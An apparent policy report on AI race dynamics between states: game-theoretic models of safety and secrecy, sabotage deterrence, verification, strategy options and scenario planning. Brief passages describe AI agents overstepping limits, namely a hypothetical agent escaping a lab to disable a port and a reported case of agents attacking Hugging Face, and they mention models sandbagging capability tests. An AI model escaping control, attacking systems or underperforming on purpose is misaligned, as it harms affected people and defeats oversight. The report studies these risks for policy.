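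If the teams know nothing, not even their own capability, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/2, because the team wins half the time and then faces the extra risk. The two effects balance at s = µ/(2e), and if this value is more than 1, both teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

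If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they have little other chance of winning. Strong teams are more careful, but they may still skimp on safety because a weaker team might overtake them by gambling.

If everyone knows everything, the leader bases its safety level, s, on the gap between the two capabilities, Δ. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore tries to overtake only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e.

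The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| Capabilities of the two teams | They know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Average of all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 when it doesn't know its competitor's capability. If it learns that the competitor is at 1.4, it lowers its safety level to 0.2, and if it learns that the competitor is at 0.4, it takes every precaution. Openness makes close races more dangerous and uneven races safer. On average it does more harm than good here, because close races are common enough.

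The difference grows as skill matters more. A disaster is likely only if both teams are weak when capabilities are private, but the teams only have to be close in capability when capabilities are public. The chance that both are weak shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of µ, while the chance that they are close shrinks in inverse proportion to µ. With µ at 10 and e still at 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with private capabilities and 9.7 percent with public ones.

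The ranking can also flip. If µ is 1 and e is 0.5, the risk is 56 percent with private capabilities and 42 percent with public ones. Every team is then weak enough to cut some corners on safety when it can't see the other's capability, whereas a leader that can see a gap of 0.5 has no need to. Both changes are needed for the ranking to flip. If µ falls to 1 but e stays at 1, the risk is 67 percent either way. If e falls to 0.5 but µ stays at 2, the risk is 19 percent with private capabilities and 23 percent with public ones. The risk is never highest when teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, but a modern laboratory can hardly choose to know so little.

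Enmity also appears to matter more than secrecy. With µ at 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 33 to 19 percent if capabilities are private, and from 42 to 23 percent if they are public. Keeping capabilities private lowers the risk by only nine percentage points at high enmity and four at low enmity.

### If the better team can lose

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage helps. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 20. The original model is the case where m is infinite.

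In this sense, a race is highly decisive if the slightly better team is sure to win, even when the prize is trivial, so decisiveness is unrelated to a decisive strategic advantage. The size of the prize enters the model through enmity, since a state minds losing more if the winner would become much more powerful.

Suppose two states are exactly equal, know it, and have an enmity of 1. In this model, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. They take every precaution if m is 2, but choose 0.4 if m is 5 and 0.1 if m is 20. When m is low, the race depends mostly on luck and cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals who can see each other are fairly careful.

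Openness can therefore be safer than secrecy. In a simulation with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing weak states that they are far behind outweighs the harm of showing close rivals that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a field's development and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they were spending heavily to get it sooner. The example fits the theory, but nobody can measure m directly. The researchers infer it from how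 confident the scientists sounded, which is a weak guide for a government deciding what to reveal about its AI.

The danger also rises if the loser can cause a disaster, for example during its own tests. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When states know nothing, e is 0.9, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would otherwise choose, unless it would otherwise have taken every precaution.

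### Laggards who gamble

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that know they are far behind to give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are less confident. In their working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states learn about a technology over many rounds. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

Suppose a laggard rates a disaster as 1 on a scale of harm and losing the race as e. If it waits, it will certainly lose. If it gambles by deploying now, it has a 10 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. It should gamble if e is above about 0.52. If its chance of winning is only 2 percent, it should gamble only if e is above about 0.85. A laggard therefore has more reason to gamble, rather than give up, the better its chance of winning and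 the more it dreads losing.

If the laggard is gambling, the race can become safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better, or wait in the hope of winning safely. But in the original model, the leader becomes more reckless when it learns that a rival has caught up. The models differ because Stafford and colleagues let states become safer as they learn, whereas the original model gives each team a fixed capability and one chance to choose.

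Both states in the working paper always know how far the other has got, so the paper doesn't compare secrecy with openness directly. But it weakens the argument that openness makes laggards more careful. A government that discovers it is two years behind might abandon the race or deploy an untested system the following week, and an outsider couldn't predict which without knowing how much that government feared losing.

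In some cases, the leader may be able to persuade the laggard not to pursue the dangerous technology by sharing other technical discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes such a pact. If the prize is large, the pact works only for certain sizes of gap between leader and laggard, so a state that hides its progress makes it harder to tell whether a pact is possible.

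### Publishing the methods themselves

So far in this section, openness has meant knowing how capable competitors are. Publishing algorithms or code also makes competitors more capable. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects this sharing to narrow the gap between competitors, leaving computing power and data as the main differences between them.

He worries that the leader would then be unable to stop. Suppose the controls for a system take six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but a developer with a one-month lead can't. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors close behind also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without the controls.

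Bostrom is more favourable to other kinds of openness. Revealing capabilities could intensify the race, but it would also help governments see when to intervene. Revealing goals could build trust, and so reduce enmity in the models, especially if competitors expected to share the benefits whoever won. He also sees a political drawback to secrecy, because open methods make it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI.

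A developer could publish early, while the technology is immature, and stop later. This resembles the policy implied by Emery-Xu and colleagues' model if m rises over time. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop publishing at any time, its openness is not a credible promise to share anything later.

He considers sharing safety methods almost entirely good, but Stafford and colleagues give a reason for doubt. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may too. A safety improvement that lowered the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then always deploy that version. At high enmity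 they may be deploying it anyway, in which case the improvement makes a disaster less likely. This seems a good reason to keep working on a safety method until it lowers the risk a lot, but not to hide one that already does.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. A CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from the American intelligence estimate that followed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". By 1959 American analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

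The CIA history traces the dispute over Soviet missile numbers to a huge gap in information, which spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed in late 1961. The estimate of that September, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. A later estimate published by the State Department found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers. By then the United States had about 40 missiles, so it had been racing to catch up with a country that had fewer.

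Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to support their model. Khrushchev hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up. But he never proved his claims, so the Americans hurried, like a team that can't see its rival and believes it is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race.

That is doubtful. The United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned how few missiles the Soviets had, although it had presumably ordered some of its own earlier. Disclosure would also have required Khrushchev to admit the shortage while he was using the threat of his missiles to win concessions. Buying more missiles is also not quite the same as being careless with them. The episode is better evidence that a bluff can provoke a rival than that the truth would have calmed it.

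The atomic bomb is a second case of a race against an imagined lead. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Like the first race, the Manhattan Project continued after the fear that started it had ended, in this case with Germany's defeat.

### What the models leave out

These models don't include spying. In reality, a state that has infiltrated its rival's laboratory unnoticed may know both sides' capabilities while the rival knows only its own, and none of the three information conditions covers this case. Espionage also transfers methods, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that it sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

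The models also simplify beliefs. A team may not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true range of possibilities and the true value of m. In 1959, by contrast, the Americans were confidently wrong about the range. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. Public excitement about a breakthrough could therefore make a race more dangerous even if both governments privately doubted it.

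The models also start with everyone already racing for a single prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the earlier decision of whether to race at all. In the view of those who advocate racing, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0, so each side should race whatever the other does. But if the risk of catastrophe made racing alone worth only 2.5, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. Secrecy would make this harder, because neither state could see that the other was holding back.

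AI that would let its owner dominate the world may also be out of reach, a possibility Mateusz considers in a LessWrong post. Both sides in the race might then get useful tools and a more dangerous military stand-off, or one might gain enough to bargain harder but not enough to dictate terms. Losing one round would be much less terrible than it is in the models, and a government that understood this would have less reason to gamble.

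Finally, governments disagree about the risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states differ in how much they would mind a disaster, and a cautious state takes fewer precautions when it races a less cautious one. But all the states agree on how likely a given shortcut is to cause a disaster. If they disagreed, the state that most underestimated the danger would tend to skip the most precautions, making it more likely to win. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians within one government may disagree too. Even in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the new figure of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers and thought that about 50 was likely, partly because he considered Soviet foreign policy too aggressive for a country with so few missiles, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence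 Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

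## What could preserve stability when no one can be sure who leads?

Analysts have proposed four main ways to keep a hidden or suspected lead in AI from causing a war or a reckless race. Governments could threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to gain a decisive lead, make their countries strong enough to survive coming second, agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them, or prepare for several outcomes before choosing a policy. Most of these proposals work better when states can see one another's projects, but some depend on that visibility much more than others.

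### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Other states have a reason to stop the project either way, and a government that expects them to do so should see little point in racing.

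A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on its rival's projects, then secretly corrupting training runs, then launching open cyberattacks, and finally bombing data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the last step could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough. The proposal also favours building data centres far from cities, so that bombing one would kill few civilians.

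Despite its similar name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a project from being finished. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor knowledge of who carried out the sabotage. They also say it only has to work for some years, until states can set up something more stable.

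MAIM requires states to see dangerous projects, know roughly what will provoke an attack, and be able to do serious damage by sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what was actually a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a new algorithm and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to build than comparable American models, which surprised senior American policymakers.

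Better spying would help, but the target has good reason to keep spies out, because they could also steal its methods. Arnold adds that a state fearing sabotage might spread false evidence that its AI was mediocre.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would push states towards inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would not know when to carry out the threat without them. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with mild interventions and escalating if the rival refuses to open up. That might work against a known project whose owner is being evasive, but a state can't escalate against a project it doesn't suspect exists.

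Hendrycks prefers to draw the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this comes very late, when the project may already be close to a decisive advantage. A state could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the whole process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond. But if it took a year and the developer hid the first eight months, rivals would have only four months to respond.

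Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can work even if they are vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. This argument is convincing for projects that rivals can see, but a government that expects its project to stay hidden has less reason to care where the line is. If rivals have a 30 percent chance of discovering the project and a 50 percent chance of stopping it once they do, the project still has an 85 percent chance of going ahead.

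Even 50 percent may be too high. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Losing 11 percent of its chips would lengthen a six-month training run by about three weeks. If a saboteur corrupts a model during training, the developer can restore an earlier copy.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates an objection he made in 2025 with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and they feared that constant scrutiny under ambiguous rules would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

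Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. Large data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival that had to protect itself would also have less money for research. Even a short delay could matter in a close race, since three months would wipe out the two- to three-month American lead that The Cipher Brief estimated. But the leader could sabotage the follower too. MIRI reports that the two sides often sabotaged each other in crisis games, and both continued to develop AI, but more slowly.

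In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a set of game-theoretic models for RAND. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. A government that sees its rival's success as the only danger would probably continue the sabotage.

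### Making second place survivable

Mueller has since proposed an alternative to MAIM with another RAND colleague. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast about the paper, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger worries about "self-induced fears", because governments are reacting to what they expect AGI to do.

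Resilience makes war less likely by reducing what a state loses if it comes second. In the basic example of a preventive attack, B attacks once it is more than 50 percent sure that A has a decisive project. If better defences reduce B's loss from that project from 0.8 to 0.5, B has to be more than 80 percent sure. If they reduce the loss to 0.4 or less, B never attacks. A can also make an attack less likely by protecting its data centres. If this cuts the chance that a strike would work from 50 to 25 percent, B doesn't attack even if its expected loss is still 0.8.

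Resilience can also make a laggard less reckless. As in the earlier example of a gambling laggard, whether a state deploys an untested system depends on how much it dreads losing. A government has much less reason to take that risk if it expects to keep its independence, its nuclear deterrent and a working economy even if it loses.

Resilience suits a secret lead because a state can prepare for an attack without knowing who is ahead. It can give hospitals backup power, keep spare parts for the electricity grid, and disconnect missile command systems from networks. But it may prepare for the wrong threat, since a hidden system could be good at something its rivals have not thought about. Resilience also has to cover the nuclear deterrent, because protecting civilian infrastructure would do little to make up for losing it.

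RAND researchers also argue that, in some plausible scenarios, a modest advantage in resilience would let firms or countries that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. This assumes that the winner has not already gained a decisive advantage, so the argument is more about who prospers in a competitive world than about how to survive a takeover.

Under Mazarr's own version, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also watch those programmes closely, keep up technically, and make their societies more resilient. He argues that MAIM gets the logic of nuclear peace backwards, because it would make the threat of striking first permanent.

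Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so that neither country faces a sudden, complete disadvantage. He allows that a single profound threshold could change this. Secrecy could have a similar effect even without a threshold. If a laboratory improved its AI steadily for eight months before revealing the result, its rivals would learn of all that progress in one day.

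Mazarr's measures also include hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which would make rivals more suspicious. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. To avoid giving this impression, a state could start by protecting hospitals, power stations and command systems, which would be less threatening than hiding its best chips.

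### Checking an agreement

States could also agree to limit AI development. They would then need verification, meaning technical and human ways to check that others keep the agreement. At a declared data centre, the owner might list the chips, and inspectors would count them and compare the total with factory and shipping records. Equipment at the site would then record the chips' activity as short codes calculated from the data. The codes would not reveal the model, but they would no longer match the data if the owner later altered it.

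The owner would also have to describe each job, for instance as answering customers' questions or training a small model. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random, repeat them on chips that both sides trust, and compare the results with the recorded codes. If the owner had lied about 1 percent of the jobs, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie with 300 random checks. If the owner had lied about 0.1 percent, that chance would fall to 26 percent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95 percent.

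No single verification method has to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. If a state found one trick that defeated all three technical layers, one in eight would escape. Many of the devices would still have to be built and tested against determined cheats.

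The AI Futures Project's Plan A would apply checks like these to nearly the whole industry. The United States and China would jointly control newly made chips, locate existing ones, audit the sites that hold them, and accept the same limits on their AI's capabilities.

Controlling new chips would soon matter more than finding every old one. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the estimated rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, chips made after the agreement began would make up 70 percent of the stock after one year and 91 percent after two. Any chips a country had hidden beforehand would therefore be a shrinking share of the total, but they could still be dangerous if software improved quickly.

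Counting chips would not reveal that a team in an audited building had found a much better algorithm, so the agreement also needs capability ceilings and evaluators who can test the models. The evaluators would have to check that the owner was showing them its newest system and that the system was not deliberately doing badly on the tests. Two states could also disagree about whether a model had crossed a ceiling, especially if it was very good at programming but poor at everything else.

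Of the four approaches, verification reduces secrecy the most, because it gives rivals evidence about who is ahead. It also requires the most cooperation, and the AI Futures Project itself gives Plan A low odds of adoption. A government that thinks it has a secret lead would have a particular reason to refuse, since inspectors might discover the lead and the ceilings would stop it from growing. A government that suspects it is behind might be more eager to sign.

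States would also need a way to respond to violations. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating, so they think the threat of sabotage could help enforce an agreement. MIRI suggests drawing the red lines much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. A chip factory is easier to see than an automated researcher, and states would have more time to respond. However, earlier red lines would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

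An agreement that held for years and then collapsed could leave the world in more danger than before. If the stock of chips grew tenfold while the agreement capped AI capability, each side could run ten times as many AI researchers on the day it left. A government that expected a collapse would want to leave first, and it might secretly prepare the software. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for such preparations.

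### Keeping several options open

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for a government that does not know which approach will work. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now so that the United States can still choose between very different policies later. In *Import AI 473* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises the seven policies that RAND considers. The last column of the table gives the main condition that would favour each one.

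| Policy | What the United States would do | Condition that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts | One country can gain and keep a decisive advantage |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | States can cooperate on restraint |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, evaluate systems and prepare for accidents | People can coexist with advanced AI |
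| Moratorium | Seek a verified global halt above certain thresholds | Danger is close and states can cooperate |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes | Governments can suppress AI programmes |
| Continuity of Society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements | Other strategies have failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development | Constraining AI is more dangerous than developing it |

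RAND's version of deterrence is more one-sided than MAIM, because the United States would stop its own frontier development and use all its national power to prevent anyone else's. RAND recommends that the government make investments that would be useful under several policies, without committing to this one or any other yet. These investments include AI safety research, ways to track AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Similarly, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a security architecture that keeps competing states stable enough for people to adapt to AI.

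Much of this preparation would be worthwhile whether the United States was secretly ahead or secretly behind, but it takes time. If verification equipment takes two years to develop and a rival's hidden system will become decisive in six months, the United States can't choose a verified halt, even if it has promised to consider one. The slowest preparations therefore have to start first, before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

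Flexibility may also worry other countries. If the United States kept open the options of building superintelligence with China and of destroying China's programme, Chinese planners would probably prepare for an attack, because they could see American investment in intelligence and cyber operations but could not know which policy a future president would choose. A strategy designed to avoid commitments is poorly suited to solving this commitment problem. The United States could reduce it by publicly giving up a few options, such as by promising not to attack civilian data centres.

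Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes. His company is among those racing, so he sees the problem up close but also has a stake in how the government responds.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

The two governments may face an AI crisis before whatever strategy they choose is fully in place. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 is meant for such a crisis, but on 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* still described it as in development.

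VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* interviews experts about how the two countries might use the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for its use to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

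Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory during a confrontation over Taiwan and disables a Chinese port. Chinese officials can see that the attack comes from American servers and may take it for the start of a war. An American official could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, list the servers involved, and say when engineers would shut them down. The Chinese could check the list against their own records. If the attack then stopped at the promised time, they would have some reason to believe the explanation.

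The channel would be much less useful for settling suspicions about a secret project, because Washington would deny having one even if it did. A state might also abuse the channel by reporting a deliberate cyberattack as an accident.

The people sending a warning also need to know what has happened. OpenAI did not work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so a hotline would not have helped before then. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it.

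A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis begins. Officials who had already used the channel for minor incidents would know whom to call and what a normal report looked like.

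The United States and China have at least one precedent for agreement. In November 2024, their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) treats that agreement as a possible foundation for further restraint. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

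Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Protecting it would be hardest for a state with a secret lead. To explain how its agent broke into a well-defended network, the state might have to reveal that it had a system that could do this. It could report only the affected servers, but then the other government would have less reason to believe that the break-in was an accident.

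## How do analysts build scenarios for the transition?

A government that wants to keep its options open has to imagine when it might need them, and analysts help by writing scenarios. A scenario describes one way the future might go, while a forecast estimates how likely something is. "There is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company will have the best AI system in 2028" is a forecast. "Suppose a Chinese company has secretly had the best system since March. What should the US Navy do?" is the start of a scenario. Like a fire drill, a scenario can be useful even if nothing like it ever happens.

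Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), describe the approach as temporarily setting aside what is most likely to consider a range of possible futures, including some that look extreme. CNAS takes a similar approach in *Superpowers and AGI*, which makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. Mitre and Predd give RAND's reason for working this way in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They accept that the timing is uncertain, but think a government that assumed AGI was impossible could have no ideas ready if it arrived.

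Modern scenario planning grew out of preparations for nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, worked out step by step how such a war might begin, how each side might respond, and what the survivors would do afterwards. Nobody had fought a war between two nuclear-armed sides, so he had no record from which to estimate probabilities. Kahn later applied the method to society as a whole, most famously in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener.

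The oil company Shell made scenario planning popular in business. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers several accounts of the future, including some in which the oil-exporting countries forced up the price of oil. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Shell's planners later said the exercise had helped the company react faster than its competitors, though nobody can know how Shell would have done without it.

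### Crossing two uncertainties

Many scenario planners use a two-axis matrix. They start with a decision, such as whether to build a new missile-warning system, and list everything that might affect it over the next ten years. They cross out whatever is nearly certain or would hardly matter. They choose the two remaining uncertainties with the largest effects, draw them as axes, and describe how the world might reach each of the four corners. Then they ask how the decision would turn out in each one.

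*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents its scenarios along two axes. One is whether automated AI research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and the other is whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. The scenarios don't match the four combinations of these axes neatly because CFG used more than two variables to build them.

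A matrix is easy to remember and draw, but it leaves out everything except the two chosen uncertainties, and it can mislead if those two affect each other. It also classifies the world by its actual state, which officials can only infer from what they see. If five companies release similar models, development looks decentralised, even if one of them has been using a much better model internally for eight months.

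### Starting from a plan's assumptions

Assumption-based planning starts with an existing plan and looks for ways it could go wrong. RAND developed the method for the US Army, and Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* after about four years of work. James Dewar later wrote a book with the same title.

The method has five steps. Suppose a government plans to rely on its missile submarines to deter a rival with better AI. Analysts first list the plan's assumptions, such as that the submarines will stay hidden, crews will receive orders, and shipyards will be able to make repairs. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable, meaning events could plausibly overturn them. The assumption that the submarines will stay hidden is probably both.

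For each of these assumptions, the analysts choose signposts, which are observable events that show it is failing, such as the rival's ships repeatedly appearing near submarines on patrol. They also choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as fitting quieter engines. Hedging actions prepare for its failure, such as putting some of the missiles on trucks. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains the difference between shaping and hedging with an unreliable car. Taking it to a garage before an important dinner is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging.

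Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, so his evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 1987 his team noticed that a proposed American military doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The drafters revised the doctrine to address this. An American AI strategy could easily rest on the same unstated assumption today.

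Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drew on this method for the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They read the existing research, drafted a few scenarios, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The interviewees disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose, and many thought the number of actors developing AGI mattered a great deal. The final report has eight scenarios, which combine two levels of centralisation with four outcomes.

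| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues say they chose these scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood. They quote Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". They also list the assumptions behind each scenario. The first, for example, assumes that being ahead in AI brings geopolitical advantage, which they say is unclear because following closely behind might be enough.

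Two of the scenarios involve secret or suspected leads. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident prompts a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China both secretly keep developing it. Each watches the other for signs of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or unusual changes in economic growth and infrastructure. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that the United States is gaining a permanent lead and takes drastic action, possibly against Taiwan.

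The report does not follow Dewar's method strictly, because it does not start with a plan. It assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world, whereas Dewar's method would examine that assumption. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, which Pavel and colleagues acknowledge may have made the scenarios too technical.

Assumption-based planning is good at finding assumptions that everyone in an organisation has stopped noticing, but its signposts work less well against an opponent who is hiding something. A state breaking the treaty in The Corked Bottle could hold back its scientific discoveries for two years, which would delay the signpost by the same amount. It could also read its rival's published list of signposts and avoid producing them. Analysts should therefore prefer signposts that are hard to hide, such as large purchases of power equipment, and should not take the absence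 of a signpost as proof that an assumption still holds.

### Crossing many variables

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s to deal with problems with too many variables for a matrix. Analysts list the variables and the values each can take, write out every combination, and discard those that contradict themselves. CFG used this method to build the scenarios it presents on two axes.

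CFG's staff started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine, leaving out those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

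The staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they considered an all-out AI race between governments unrealistic without automated AI research, so they dropped every combination that had the race but not the automation. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and the four rules CFG describes would together leave 210. The staff cut the number to about ten mainly by grouping similar combinations and keeping those they thought most useful to policymakers, so the final set depends heavily on their judgement.

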